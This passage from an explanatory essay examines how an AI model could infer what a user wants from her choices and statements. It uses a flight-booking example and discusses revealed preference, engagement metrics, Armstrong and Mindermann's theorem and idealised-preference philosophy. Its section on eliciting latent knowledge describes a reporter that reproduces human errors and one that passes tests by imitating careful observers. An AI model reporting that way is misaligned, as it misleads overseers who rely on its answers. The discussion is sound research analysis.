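People also have preferences about things they can't choose. The user may want her plane to land on time, and may pay more for certain airlines because of it, but she can't choose whether it does. Some economists therefore define a preference by what a person *would* choose if she could. That gives up Samuelson's original aim, since nobody can observe a choice that a person never faces. A researcher could ask her what she would choose, but would then be relying on stated choices again.

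The usual defence is that economists only need to predict behaviour, so they can define a technical term, which the chapter writes as "preference*", for whatever ranking a person's choices imply. Romeo then prefers* death to eloping, but we can't infer from this what he wanted. This is good enough for some purposes. For example, an airline deciding how many seats it can sell at $420 doesn't need to know why people buy them.

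Mistaken beliefs can also spoil predictions. Beck discusses the philosopher Johanna Thoma's example of Sam, who eats a spoonful of wasabi thinking it is avocado cream. Anyone who concludes that Sam likes wasabi by the spoonful will probably predict Sam's later choices wrongly. Thoma defends behaviourism by describing the options as the chooser sees them, including any perceived feature that would change the choice. Beck replies that finding out which features would change Sam's choice means finding out what motivates Sam, which behaviourists had hoped to avoid. This is a strong objection to the view that preferences are nothing but choices, but it matters less to a forecaster willing to use any information that improves the forecast.

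The defence is weaker for an assistant than for a forecaster, because the assistant acts on the user's behalf and often has information that she lacks. A friend who knew that Juliet was alive but followed Romeo's preference* would have helped him find the poison. Similarly, if an assistant has read the whole list of tickets but books the one it correctly predicts the user would have chosen, it repeats her oversight.

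### An impulsive self and a deliberate self

Even a fully informed person can act against her own judgement. *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) gives the example of a party guest who has eaten nearly a whole bowl of potato chips. The host could conclude she loves chips and refill the bowl, but she may be hoping someone will take it away.

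Their paper applies this idea to online platforms that show people a stream of posts or videos. Each user has two selves. The impulsive self reacts to the current item, and if the item appeals to it, the user moves on to the next one without considering whether to leave. Otherwise the deliberate self decides. The deliberate self also decides whether to visit the platform in the first place, and it takes into account how long the impulsive self is likely to keep her there. Four quantities describe a visit:

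- $\bar v$ is the average value of an item to the deliberate self, for as long as it is still interested.
- $W$ is the value of what the user could be doing elsewhere in the time that one item takes.
- $q$ is the chance, after each item, that the deliberate self still wants more.
- $p$ is the chance that an item appeals to the impulsive self. Kleinberg and colleagues call this the content's "moreishness".

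A session has two phases. In the first, the deliberate self is interested, and the user gains $\bar v - W$ on average from each item. This phase lasts $1/(1-q)$ items on average. In the second, the deliberate self has had enough, but the user stays for as long as the impulsive self keeps reacting, which adds $p/(1-p)$ items on average. Each of these costs her $W$ and gives her nothing. If she visits at all, then, on average,

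$$\text{session length} = \frac{1}{1-q} + \frac{p}{1-p}, \qquad \text{benefit} = \frac{\bar v - W}{1-q} - \frac{pW}{1-p}.$$

If the expected benefit is negative, she stays away.

Suppose $\bar v = 1.5$, $W = 1$ and $q = 0.9$. The deliberate self then wants 10 items on average and gains half a unit from each. The table shows what happens as the platform makes its content more moreish and changes nothing else.

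| Moreishness $p$ | Items she wants | Items she watches | Benefit to her |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 10 | 5 |
| 0.5 | 10 | 11 | 4 |
| 0.8 | 10 | 14 | 1 |
| 0.83 (five-sixths) | 10 | 15 | 0 |
| Higher | 10 | None, because she stays away | 0 |

In the third row, she gains $10 \times 0.5 = 5$ in the first phase and loses 4 in the second. A company that measures only session length will see it rise by half and assume that the product is improving, until the user suddenly quits. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that whenever moreishness is the only thing that changes, the content that maximises use leaves the user with no benefit. They assume that the platform is trying to make its users happy, so the failure comes from treating use as a measure of benefit rather than from greed.

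Longer sessions can also be a good sign. If $p$ stays at 0 and the content holds the deliberate self's interest for 14 items instead of 10, her benefit rises from 5 to 7. A session of 14 items can therefore be worth 7 to her or only 1, and the company can't tell which from the session's length.

Moreishness can even help when it comes with better content. Suppose the value of an item rises with its moreishness, so that $\bar v = 1.5 + 0.4p$. The user's benefit increases from 5 at $p = 0$ to 6 at $p = 0.5$, then falls. It reaches zero at about $p = 0.9$, where sessions are longest (nearly 19 items). So a company that tried to eliminate every unwanted minute would leave the user slightly worse off than one that allowed a few.

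Asking users can help the company find out which situation it is in. If a user says she wanted about 10 items and the log shows 14, the four extra items imply that $p/(1-p) = 4$, so $p = 0.8$. The company needs both numbers to work this out. The calculation assumes that she can accurately report how much she wanted, and people may be poor judges of that.

In the model, the user's actual preferences are defined as those of the deliberate self. The model can be used to work out what happens if some behaviour consists of lapses, but not to determine whether a particular action is one. Booking a $420 flight may well be the considered choice, since entering card details takes several minutes, which is a long time for an impulse to last. The word "cheapest" could even come from the impulsive self, as a quick reaction to the lowest number on the screen.

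### Twitter's ranking and what its users said they wanted

*Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2023) tested whether a ranking based on behaviour shows people what they say they want. Twitter (now X) ranked posts by predicting ten kinds of engagement, including replies, reposts and staying on a post for at least two minutes. In the company's own experiments, people spent more time on the platform with this ranking than with a list of recent posts.

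In February 2023, Milli and colleagues recruited 806 American Twitter users. A browser extension collected and hid the first ten posts that Twitter's ranking would have shown each person. For comparison, the researchers also collected the ten most recent posts from the accounts that the person followed, because someone who follows angry accounts will see angry posts under any ranking. Participants then read both sets mixed together in random order. For each post, they reported the emotions its author expressed, the emotions they felt themselves, and whether they wanted to see posts like it on Twitter. If a post was political, they also reported its leaning, whether it attacked the other side, and how it made them feel about each side.

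The table shows some of the differences between the two sets, measured in standard deviations, which describe how much ratings varied among the most recent posts. Positive numbers mean that the posts Twitter's ranking chose were rated higher.

| What participants rated | Difference |
|---|---|
| Anger expressed, all posts | +0.47 |
| Anger expressed, political posts only | +0.75 |
| Hostility towards the other political side | +0.24 |
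| Reader's own anger, all posts | +0.27 |
| Reader's own happiness, all posts | +0.12 |
| Wanting to see such posts, all posts | +0.06 |
| Wanting to see such posts, political posts only | −0.18 |

Across all posts, people slightly preferred the ones the ranking selected. But the political posts it selected were angrier, and people wanted them less than the political posts it would have replaced. People also felt worse about the other political side after reading the ranking's selection. A single overall score would have hidden this mismatch on political posts, and an assistant's developer could miss a similar mismatch by averaging results over flights, groceries and phone contracts.

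The differences in what people wanted are small, and the experiment doesn't show that individuals contradicted themselves. Milli and colleagues didn't record whether participants engaged with the posts they later rejected, so the evidence about behaviour comes from the design of the ranking and from Twitter's own tests. Kirk and colleagues recorded which chatbot each person spoke to first and also asked the same people for explicit judgements. In both studies, though, the behaviour took little effort, such as lingering on a post or speaking to one chatbot first, and is a much weaker sign of what someone wants than paying $420.

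Some participants may also have rejected angry posts because it sounds better to do so. Milli and colleagues' second analysis, which was exploratory, gives some reason to doubt that this fully explains their choices. They built a new list for each person from the ten posts that person wanted most, out of the roughly 20 the person had rated. The new list was less angry and less partisan than Twitter's ranking, but most of the improvement came from dropping posts by the other side and attacks on the reader's own side, while attacks on the other side stayed about as common. People who only wanted to appear fair-minded would presumably have rejected those too.

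This result challenges the assumption that asking people what they want brings out their better judgement. Milli and colleagues suggest that favouring one's own political side may be partly a deliberate preference. They also point out that they had few posts to choose from, about half of them from Twitter's ranking, so people had little chance to ask for civil posts from the other side. When the researchers broke ties between equally wanted posts by choosing the less hostile ones, the list became far less hostile without leaning further towards the reader's own side. However, that rule adds a social aim to users' preferences, so the list no longer reflects only what they said they wanted.

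### Which record should be the yardstick?

There is a good case for testing a model against behaviour, since actual choices are free of hypothetical bias. By this standard, the flight user's model should buy the direct ticket for $420. If she knows her options and has been booking carefully, that is probably the right ticket. If she has been breaking her budget or overlooking the $345 ticket, a model can match her choices perfectly and still repeat her mistake on every trip.

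The severity of the problem depends on how the behaviour came about. A considered purchase from a short, clear list is better evidence than one made under a countdown timer, and both are better than a click. A developer who tests the assistant against behaviour should therefore be selective about which behaviour counts, but can't tell from the bookings alone which ones the user made carefully.

Statements are less exposed to temptation than choices, but the model that best matches hers would pick the $310 ticket, which means nine hours in an airport. She asked for the cheapest fare, but her answer depended on what she imagined the options to be, so the objection about beliefs applies to statements as much as to choices. A more specific question would help. If she saw the three tickets and their layovers, she might say she prefers the $345 one.

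Which ticket would make her happier is a separate question. She could expect to enjoy the direct flight more and still choose the cheapest ticket because she is saving for her sister's wedding. That wouldn't be irrational, and an assistant that bought the more enjoyable flight would be acting against her preference.

*Learning (meta-)preferences* concludes that neither what people say nor what they do deserves automatic priority. It discusses cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, a method in which an AI system tries to learn a person's goals on the assumption that the person knows them and acts to achieve them. When that assumption is false, the system could treat either the person's actions or their statements as showing the true goals, and nothing in the method's design favours one over the other. Language models already differ in which they follow. In Ellis and Huang's lotteries,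 when written instructions and past choices disagreed, Claude followed the instructions more often than GPT-5.4 did.

The post proposes that the system also learn meta-preferences, which are preferences about how one's own preferences and decisions should work. The system starts from the preferences that the person's behaviour reveals and corrects for influences the person would rather not have, such as prejudice or procrastination. An influence counts as a bias only if the person regards it as one. For the flight user, a liking for comfort that costs her money is a bias only if she wishes it didn't affect her bookings.

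This gives the assistant a reason to investigate the conflict instead of picking a side. Several explanations fit the same words and bookings, and they lead to different tickets:

| Why she says "cheapest" and books direct | What would support this | Ticket to buy |
|---|---|---|
| She meant "cheapest without a long wait" | She takes short layovers when the website lists them near the top | $345 |
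| She has a budget and keeps breaking it | She regrets the cost afterwards and asks for help sticking to the budget | $310, or $345 if the budget allows |
| She pays to fly direct only before meetings | Her calendar shows meetings after the direct flights | $420 before a meeting, otherwise a cheaper one |
| She feels that she ought to be thrifty | She remains happy with her direct flights and doesn't want to change | $420 |

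Much of this evidence still comes from asking her, so the method again relies on stated preferences, though higher-order ones. The way the assistant asks could also influence the answer. She may say yes both to "Should I stop you overspending?" and to "Should I spare you long layovers?" To reduce this risk, the post suggests using data that the system had no chance to influence, such as the person's behaviour over the previous year. It also gives higher-order preferences priority over lower ones, but says the right weighting is unclear. A user who endorses thrift in general may still be right to ignore it on the day of a funeral.

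Conflicts between what a user says and does also affect how a developer should score the model. In the invented set of 20 trips, the user said she would take the cheapest fare 16 times and bought it 9 times, so her words and actions disagreed on at least 7 trips. No prediction can match both records on those trips. Even if there were only 7, the best possible model would get 33 of the 40 comparisons right, an average of 82.5% across the two match rates. The developer should therefore report results separately for trips where the records agree and trips where they disagree. When the records agree, a wrong prediction matches neither. When they disagree, the match rate shows which record the model follows, but the developer needs other evidence to decide whether it should.

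## Why correct predictions do not settle what a person wants

More data about the flight user would rule out some explanations for the gap between her words and her bookings. But Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) proved in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that even a complete record of someone's behaviour doesn't determine what the person wants. An observer also has to assume something about how the person makes decisions.

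### Planners and rewards

Armstrong and Mindermann describe a person as a combination of two things. The reward function $R$ represents what the person wants, by giving every action in every situation a number between −1 and 1. The planner $p$ turns the reward function into behaviour, and it includes all of the person's reasoning, habits, oversights and biases. The resulting behaviour is a policy, $\pi$, which lists what the person does in each situation:

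$$p(R) = \pi.$$

An observer sees only $\pi$ and has to work out $p$ and $R$. Armstrong and Mindermann make this as easy as possible by assuming that the observer knows the whole policy and can predict every action. A preference model with this knowledge would have a 100% match rate on any set of choices a tester picked.

The user's policy includes what she says, because answering a question is an action. She might say "cheapest" when someone asks about fares and click on the direct flight when she books, and both actions are part of her policy. A developer who adds her stated choices to her actual ones knows more of the policy, but the result already assumes that the observer knows all of it.

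### Three explanations of the same bookings

Suppose the user always books the direct flight for $420, and takes the $345 ticket with the two-hour layover if the direct flight has sold out. She never takes the $310 ticket with the nine-hour layover. Here are three explanations, with invented rewards:

| Planner | Reward for $310, $345 and $420 | Ticket that would serve her best |
|---|---|---|
| Rational: takes the ticket with the highest reward | 0.2, 0.5, 0.8 | $420 |
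| Anti-rational: takes the ticket with the lowest reward | −0.2, −0.5, −0.8 | $310 |
| Indifferent: books direct if possible, otherwise the shorter layover, whatever the rewards are | 0, 0, 0 | Any of them |

All three models predict every booking correctly. In the second, she would love to spend nine hours in an airport but always picks the ticket she likes least. In the third, she follows a fixed routine and doesn't care what results.

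The paper's first theorem is that for any behaviour $\pi$ and any reward function, some planner produces $\pi$ from that reward function. The proof uses a planner that ignores its input and always produces $\pi$. Behaviour alone therefore cannot rule out any reward function. One well-chosen booking resolved the earlier difficulty with price and stops, but no further booking can separate these three explanations.

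Opposite rewards can also explain the same choice, each with believable reasoning. In Armstrong and Mindermann's example, Alice is playing poker against Bob, holds a very strong hand, and calls his bet. She may want to win money and believe her hand is probably better. Or she may want to flatter Bob by letting him win, and believe from his confidence that his hand is better. Both explanations predict the call, but their reward functions are exact opposites.

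An assistant that guesses a person's preferences wrong can do a lot of harm. Its regret is the reward that the person loses compared with the best available option. Armstrong and Mindermann use a result by Everitt and colleagues to show that, whatever the assistant does, some reward function makes its regret at least half of the worst possible. For example, suppose the assistant must buy one of two tickets, each worth between −1 and 1 to the user. If it buys the first, the user may value that ticket at −1 and the other at 1, so the loss is 2, the largest possible. Choosing by coin toss reduces the worst-case expected loss to 1, and no other strategy reduces it further.

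### Why simplicity does not help

Nobody would take the second or third explanation of the bookings seriously, and one might hope to rule them out by preferring simpler explanations. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, $K$, which is the length of the shortest computer program that outputs a full description of something. Their argument has three steps:

1. Take any planner and reward function that produce the person's behaviour. A short program can apply one to the other, so a description of the pair already contains a description of the behaviour.
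2. Another short program can turn the behaviour into the third explanation, which consists of a planner that always produces this behaviour and a reward of zero for everything.
3. The third explanation is therefore at most slightly longer than any other explanation that fits, including the true one.

If $p_\pi$ is the planner that ignores rewards, and $c$ is the length of the extra instructions, then

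$$K(p_\pi, 0) \le K(p, R) + c.$$

The same reasoning applies to the explanation that she wants to do exactly what she does, which assigns a reward of 1 to each action she takes and 0 to all others.

Reversing an explanation also adds little complexity, since it only requires changing the signs of the reward and the planner. The formula fitted to the user's bookings scored each ticket by *minus* a weighted sum of price and stops, and she tended to choose the highest score. The reversed version removes the minus sign and has her tend to choose the lowest score. It is no more complicated, yet it implies that she wants to pay more and stop more often.

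| Claim | Status | Main assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Any reward function is compatible with any behaviour | Proved | Any planner is allowed |
| Absurd explanations are among the simplest that fit | Proved | A "reasonable" programming language, in which the conversions above are short |
| An explanation and its reverse are about equally simple | Proved | The same |
| The explanation that people would find reasonable is not among the simplest | Conjectured | No formal definition of "reasonable" exists for explanations |

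The assumption about the language is necessary because someone could design a language that expresses the true explanation in a single character and makes all the others extremely long. The simplest explanation would then be the true one, but only because the designer already knew which one was true. What makes a language reasonable is an open question, although the required conversions are short in ordinary programming languages.

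Armstrong and Mindermann support the conjecture by arguing that a realistic explanation must include how strong each bias is in each situation. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers influenced how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. An explanation without such details would be wrong about which purchases were mistakes. Their argument is plausible, but the main difficulty would remain even if the true explanation were one of the simplest, because its reverse would also be one of the simplest.

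Changing the measure of complexity doesn't help much either. Armstrong and Mindermann sketch a proof that the problem remains when the measure counts a program's running time as well as its length. Requiring the planner and the reward function to be equally complex would exclude the simplest absurd pairs, but someone could combine parts of those pairs to meet the requirement.

### When the assistant has to do more than imitate

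Even a perfect match rate does not show which explanation of the user's behaviour is right, because several can fit the same purchases. This ambiguity is harmless as long as the assistant buys only what she would have bought, since every explanation that fits leads to the same purchase, but it matters when the assistant tries to correct her mistakes. Which purchases are mistakes, if any, depends on which explanation is right.

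The alignment researcher Paul Christiano reached a similar conclusion by a less formal argument in a post on the AI Alignment Forum. He imagines having unlimited computing power and a table of what a person would do after any sequence of observations, and trying to find any reasonable approximation to what the person wants. He calls this the "easy goal inference problem" because a real system would have less to work with, and he considers it far from solved. Predicting the person more accurately only helps an assistant imitate them better. An assistant that is meant to do better than the person also needs a model of the person's mistakes, to determine which parts of the behaviour to keep. Christiano doubts that such a model would be any easier to write than a complete model of human behaviour, and developers can't train one by rewarding accurate predictions.

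He makes an exception for narrow tasks such as driving from one place to another, where people act fairly rationally and a simple model of error is good enough. Buying one ticket from a short list may also be narrow enough, but deciding how much of a family's income to spend on travel probably isn't.

New situations pose a more practical problem. Armstrong and Mindermann's observer knows what the person would do in every situation, but a real assistant has a limited record and must infer the rest. It may also have options that the user never had, such as checking fares every hour for three weeks. The user has no habit for it to copy in such cases, so it must rely on some idea of what she is trying to achieve.

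A model that is wrong about what a person wants can still predict most of their choices. In another post on the same forum, Steinhardt and Evans imagine someone who does a boring task for 99 days to reach an important goal on day 100. A system that assumes the person enjoys boring tasks is right 99% of the time. Similarly, a traveller might put up with 99 bad connections on one airline to earn lifetime lounge access. An assistant that concluded she liked layovers would have an almost perfect match rate, and would keep booking them after she had earned the access. Steinhardt and Evans suggest giving extra weight to the few predictions that are closely tied to a person's goals, which here would mean the first booking after she qualifies.

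### Predicting her answer or tracking her preference

*Eliciting latent knowledge*, a report from the Alignment Research Center (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), describes a related problem in which a hypothetical AI system guards a diamond and predicts what a security camera will show. The system may also have predicted that a thief will tamper with the camera, although the picture will look normal. Its developers therefore train a component called the reporter to answer questions such as "Is the diamond still there?", using examples that people labelled after watching the video.

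The reporter this training produces could be either a direct translator, which reports what the system has worked out about the room, or a human simulator, which reports what a person watching the video would believe. The two give the same answers and do equally well in training when people judge the video correctly, but the human simulator does better when people make mistakes, because it reproduces them.

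We can make the same distinction for preferences. An answer predictor outputs the ticket the user will say she wants. A preference tracker outputs the ticket that best fits what she wants, given everything the assistant knows about the tickets. Their outputs match as long as she understands the options.

Suppose a tester shows her 100 lists of flights. On ten of them, the ticket she picks involves landing at Heathrow and leaving from Gatwick, which the website mentions only in small print. She misses this each time, and she would have picked another ticket if she had noticed. The tester records her answers, points out the small print, and lets her choose again. With an ideal version of each model, the match rates would be:

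| Model | Her first answers | Her answers after reading the small print |
|---|---|---|
| Answer predictor | 100% | 90% |
| Preference tracker | 90% | 100% |

A developer who used only the first column would choose the answer predictor and discard the model that could have spared the user the trip across London. The two models are indistinguishable on the 90 ordinary lists, so to separate them the tester has to know something about the options that the user doesn't. Christiano and colleagues consider a similar method for the diamond. In their method, the person who plans a way to fool the other observers also labels the result, because that person knows what really happened.

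They then describe how a bad reporter could also pass this test by simulating a much more careful observer, who checks for every trick a human might think of. Such a reporter would fail only when the AI system used a trick that no human understood. Similarly, an answer predictor could learn to predict what the user would say after reading the small print. For flights, this would be nearly as good as a preference tracker, since anyone can explain a change of airport in a sentence. It would be less reassuring for a pension or a medical treatment whose consequences the user couldn't follow even after an explanation.

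Rewarding a model for disagreeing with people does not solve the problem. The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* discusses a proposal to favour reporters whose answers vary more. A human simulator could meet this criterion by picking at random among the possibilities consistent with what an observer sees. An assistant with a similar incentive could overrule the user's answers arbitrarily.

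The comparison with the diamond is limited because Christiano and colleagues deliberately consider only questions with definite answers, such as whether the diamond is in the room. If what the user wants is whatever she would say once she knew the facts, a model that predicted her informed answers well enough would also predict what she wants. But if she would call herself thrifty even then, because she likes how it sounds, her informed answers could still be wrong about what she wants, and a test made up entirely of her answers would not reveal the error.

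### The inversion problem

Kleinberg et al. (2023), in *The Inversion Problem*, describe the gap between behaviour and wants as a practical problem for machine learning. Developers often predict behaviour when they want to learn about a mental state, such as a preference or an expert's considered judgement. The data don't measure the mental state, so developers have to work backwards from behaviour to infer it. Kleinberg et al. compare this to sonar, in which a submarine records how long a sound takes to return and uses physics to convert that time into a distance. To infer a mental state from behaviour, developers would need psychology in place of physics.

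Kleinberg et al. give the example of a system that learns to read X-rays from radiologists' diagnoses. Hospitals want the radiologists' expertise, but the system learns whatever they wrote down, including their errors. Some studies suggest that these errors may be up to 25% more common at the end of a shift. More diagnoses from tired radiologists would help the system predict what tired radiologists write. Separating fatigue from expertise would require knowing how long each radiologist had been working, and Kleinberg et al. say developers typically don't collect this information.

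Comparing quick behaviour with slower behaviour can help a developer distinguish automatic reactions from considered preferences. In a study of Facebook that Kleinberg et al. describe, the site ranked posts by friends of another race or religion lower than posts by other friends, though users said they valued both equally. The researchers didn't find this pattern in friend recommendations, where people choose more deliberately. The difference suggests that the bias in the post ranking came from automatic reactions.

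Comparing quick choices with slower ones gives only limited evidence of what a user wants. The flight user might book direct on 80% of trips when she decides within a minute, and on 65% when she takes ten minutes. With an hour to think, she might still book direct 65% of the time, or the share might fall to 50%. The record contains no hour-long decisions, so any estimate depends on a psychological model of how deliberation affects choice. Kleinberg et al. point out that psychology rarely offers models precise enough for this, because most predict only the direction of an effect. The assistant must also make an assumption about her planner, namely that her slower choices are closer to what she wants.

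They also suggest asking a small sample of people what they want on reflection, then applying the results to similar people. And they argue that partial solutions are useful. In their example, a "smart pantry" that restocks whatever its owner eats could keep buying fruit and vegetables, but allow for more than one explanation of why the Doritos disappear so quickly. A flight assistant could likewise buy a ticket without asking if every believable explanation leads to the same one, and otherwise ask the user.

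### Assuming a model of human error

Armstrong and Mindermann leave open the possibility of inferring preferences, but conclude that it requires normative assumptions about what counts as rational or what people are likely to want, which can't be learned from observation alone. The Bradley–Terry model already includes one such assumption, that every mistake is random.

People's mistakes often aren't random. Steinhardt and Evans simulated a woman called Alice who has nine days to finish a tedious task and leaves it until the last day. After six days, a model that allowed only for random mistakes assigned a high probability to her not caring about the task. When she finished it on the last day, the model attributed all her behavior to random error, and its estimate returned roughly to where it had started. A second model, which allowed for hyperbolic discounting (giving too much weight to immediate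 costs and rewards), never assigned a high probability to her not caring.

The flight user's fitted weights, which implied that a stop bothers her as much as paying $150, could be wrong for a similar reason. Suppose the website always lists the direct flight first, and being first adds 1.1 to a ticket's utility in the formula. The same bookings then imply a stop weight of 2.2 instead of 3.3, while the price weight stays at 2.2 per $100, so a stop bothers her only as much as paying $100. If the direct flight costs $120 extra, both versions predict that she will book it about 66% of the time on that website. But an assistant that buys on her behalf should choose the direct flight under the first version and the connecting flight under the second.

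An experiment that shuffled the list could show whether the order affects her choices, but not whether the effect is a mistake. She might trust the website's recommendations, and so have a good reason to choose a ticket near the top. Most people would call the effect a mistake, and they would probably be right, but they would be relying on a normative assumption.

How much damage does a slightly wrong model of error do? Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, found a bad answer and a good one. The bad answer is that, when people choose from a continuous range of actions such as steering angles, an arbitrarily small error in the model can produce an enormous error in the inferred reward. However, their proof constructs a person who deviates from the model at exactly the actions in the data, which is unlikely to happen by chance.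 (Picking one of three tickets isn't a continuous choice, either.)

The good answer requires a condition called strong log-concavity. Roughly, if making layovers more unpleasant has made someone less likely to choose them, making them more unpleasant still can't make her more likely to. Let $\theta^*$ be the person's true weights, $\tilde\theta$ the inferred weights, and $D$ the average difference between the person's choice probabilities and the model's, measured by a standard quantity called KL divergence. Then

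$$\text{average of } \lVert \tilde\theta - \theta^* \rVert^2 \;\le\; \frac{2}{m}\,D,$$

where $m$ is larger when the fit gets worse more quickly as the weights move away from their best values. Halving the error in the model of the person halves this limit. In simulations and in a video game with real human players, small errors in the model didn't lead to large errors in the inferred reward.

*Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2022) works out how far a person can depart from the standard models before the inferences become faulty. Their later paper, *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024), concludes that very mild departures can cause very large errors, which is a more pessimistic result than that of Hong and colleagues. The results are compatible because Hong and colleagues' guarantee requires an added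 condition that real people may not meet.

Their guarantee also doesn't solve Armstrong and Mindermann's problem. The quantity $D$ compares what the person and the model would each do with the true reward function. A developer who doesn't know that function can't calculate $D$, and so can't tell whether the model is nearly right.

An accurate model of a person's errors can help reveal what they want. *Human irrationality* (2021) gives an example in which a rational person avoids a hole whatever rewards lie beyond it, so their behaviour doesn't show which reward they prefer. An over-optimistic person takes the risk and heads for the larger reward, so an observer who knows about the optimism can infer the preference.

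### Learning the errors from data

A developer could try to learn the planner from behaviour instead of assuming a particular bias. Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019), in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, tested this with a planner that could be adjusted to fit the data. Learning the planner sometimes gave better estimates of the reward than assuming the wrong bias. But the adjustable planner only approximated an exact one, and this reduced accuracy far more than the learning improved it. They recommended combining flexible learning with what psychologists already know about human biases.

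Better methods might reduce the loss from approximation, but they won't remove the need for prior knowledge, since an unrestricted learner could settle on the anti-rational planner and fit the data perfectly. Observing the same person in many similar tasks helps only if the developer assumes that the person's biases stay the same across tasks.

### Relying on shared psychology

People infer each other's preferences all the time, and their inferences often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem applies to people too, so they must share assumptions that don't come from observation and simplicity alone. According to *Modeling the Mistakes of Boundedly Rational Agents* (2021), even 18-month-old infants seem to allow for other people's errors when working out what those people are trying to do.

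Language models may have absorbed some of these assumptions from human writing. *From Weights to Words* (Wojtowicz, Nayak and Andreas, 2026) gives the example of a student who chooses Brown University over Penn State. People assume that the student wanted small classes or a liberal arts education, not a name near the start of the alphabet. A standard statistical model lacks these assumptions and could attribute the choice to any difference between the options.

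Wojtowicz and colleagues asked a language model to write reasons for choosing each option in many pairs, and to condense the reasons into 10 to 15 themes, such as emotional depth for films. They then fitted each person's preferences using only these themes. In experiments on moral dilemmas with 450 people and on films with 449, the themes predicted held-out choices better than the same number of random dimensions did. Letting people correct the model's inferences in words improved the predictions further. Participants also preferred the resulting descriptions of themselves in direct comparisons.

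This is good evidence that using a language model to judge what counts as a reason helps with prediction. It is weaker evidence about mistaken choices, because the test still relied on people's choices and approval. If someone picks films out of habit and enjoys few of them, predicting their next pick more accurately doesn't reveal that.

Shared psychology does rule out the anti-rational traveller, since any person or language model would reject the idea that someone books direct flights because she longs for layovers. But a traveller who pays for comfort and a traveller who keeps breaking her budget are both ordinary, so the assistant can't work out which one it is working for from common sense about people in general. It has to look for signs specific to her, such as regret after paying, and it needs common sense again to interpret them.

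People's common sense also varies. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a study in which Americans and Indians gave systematically different explanations for the same behaviour. A language model that had mainly learned one culture's assumptions might treat $110 for a direct flight as money well spent, while the user and her family would call it a lapse.

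## Idealised preferences: what they are and whether a person has them

Calling a $420 booking a lapse requires a standard other than what the user did. Many philosophers base that standard on the user's own preferences, and say she made a mistake if she would have wanted something else after learning the facts and thinking clearly. Sobel (2009), in *Subjectivism and Idealization*, traces the idea to John Stuart Mill's test of competent judges. Under that test, if someone fully acquainted with two options prefers one of them, leaving moral considerations aside, that option is better for them.

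A person can desire something that would make them unhappy, or have no desire for something they would enjoy. In Sobel's examples, a woman longs to marry her high-school sweetheart, although they would be miserable together, and someone who has never tasted pineapple has no desire for it, although they would love it. A preference model that perfectly predicted both people's stated choices would reproduce these errors, so an assistant relying on it would help the woman arrange the wedding and would not suggest pineapple to the other person.

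### Brandt, Railton and Yudkowsky

The philosopher Richard Brandt called a desire rational if it would survive "maximal criticism and correction by facts and logic" (quoted in Loeb 1995, *Full-Information Theories of Individual Good*). He called this process cognitive psychotherapy. The person vividly and repeatedly brings the relevant facts to mind at moments when they bear on the desire, and some desires fade.

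Suppose the flight user grew up in a household that could barely pay its rent, and she still feels uneasy about any fare above the lowest. In Brandt's therapy, she would picture her present bank balance and the nine hours in a departure lounge every time she searched for a flight. If the unease faded, her wish for the cheapest fare would be irrational in his sense, but if it persisted, the wish would be rational despite its origin in her childhood. A tester can carry out a small part of this therapy by reminding her of a few facts over several weeks. A preference model that predicted which of her choices would stay the same after the reminders would pass a relevant but very incomplete test on Brandt's account.

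Peter Railton's 1986 account distinguishes the actual user from an ideal version of her, who knows everything about her and her circumstances, imagines it all vividly and makes no errors of reasoning. On this account, what is good for the actual user is what this ideal adviser would want her to want. The distinction is necessary because the adviser's wishes for herself would be little use to the actual user. For example, an adviser who already knows every fare has no reason to compare prices, but would want the actual user to compare them.

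Shemmer (2011), in *Full Information, Well-Being, and Reasonable Desires*, argues that this adviser can reasonably want less for her than Railton supposed. It can't reasonably want her to have a desire that would be irrational for her, or one she has no rational way of acquiring. Its advice therefore depends on what it could reliably convey to her.

If Railton is right, the usual test uses a slightly wrong question. The tester asks the user which ticket she would take, but needs to know which ticket she would recommend to someone who knows less. She can give such advice after a trip, when she knows how the layover went, by saying which ticket her earlier self should have bought. A model could predict that answer too.

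The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed coherent extrapolated volition in 2004 as a goal for a very powerful AI system acting for all of humanity. Applied to one person, it is roughly what she would want if she knew more, thought faster and were more like the person she wishes she were. The last condition lets her ideals override her preferences, which they cannot do in Brandt's therapy. If she wishes she cared less about comfort, the extrapolation could remove her taste for direct flights even if no amount of information would. A test of a preference model would then have to cover what sort of traveller she wants to be. Two users with the same bookings and the same answers about tickets could differ on that, and a match rate calculated from tickets would not show the difference.

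### Whether one mind could compare everything

All three accounts describe someone who knows far more than any real person. Sobel (1994), in *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being*, argues that nobody could know enough in the required way. To compare two lives fairly, the ideal self has to know what each would be like to live, and a description won't always convey that. Suppose, then, that it lives all of them. Gwern's *Against utilitarianism*, a reconstruction of the argument, describes two ways of doing this:

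- A serial agent lives the lives one after another and remembers them all. But its memories change the later experiences. Sobel's example is a first kiss. After dozens of them, the agent can't experience the next as someone would who had never kissed anyone.
- An amnesiac agent forgets each life before it starts the next, so every first kiss is a first. But its judgements at different times may conflict, and it then needs some way to weigh them against one another.

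Sobel also thinks that human limitations "play a fundamental role in shaping our capacity to value" (quoted in Murphy 1999), so removing them removes part of what makes people value things. An adviser with unlimited time, for instance, might not see why seven hours in an airport would matter to anyone.

Rosati (1995), in *Full Information Accounts of the Good*, criticises the idea of an adviser who can survey all of a person's possible lives from a neutral standpoint. People see their options from a perspective shaped by their temperament and concerns. The traits that let someone fully appreciate life as a hermit may prevent them from appreciating life as a politician. If the adviser has to become very different from the user to appreciate both, it is unclear why the user should care what it thinks. Norlin (1995), reviewing Rosati's paper, points out that this worry assumes a person's good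 must connect with what she cares about.

Rosati also objects that these accounts identify a person with her current motivations, when she may hold ideals that conflict with them. Beaulieu, in *The normative authority of our fully informed judgments*, replies that her ideals are among her motivations. The user who wishes she were thriftier already has that wish, so an informed version of her could take it into account.

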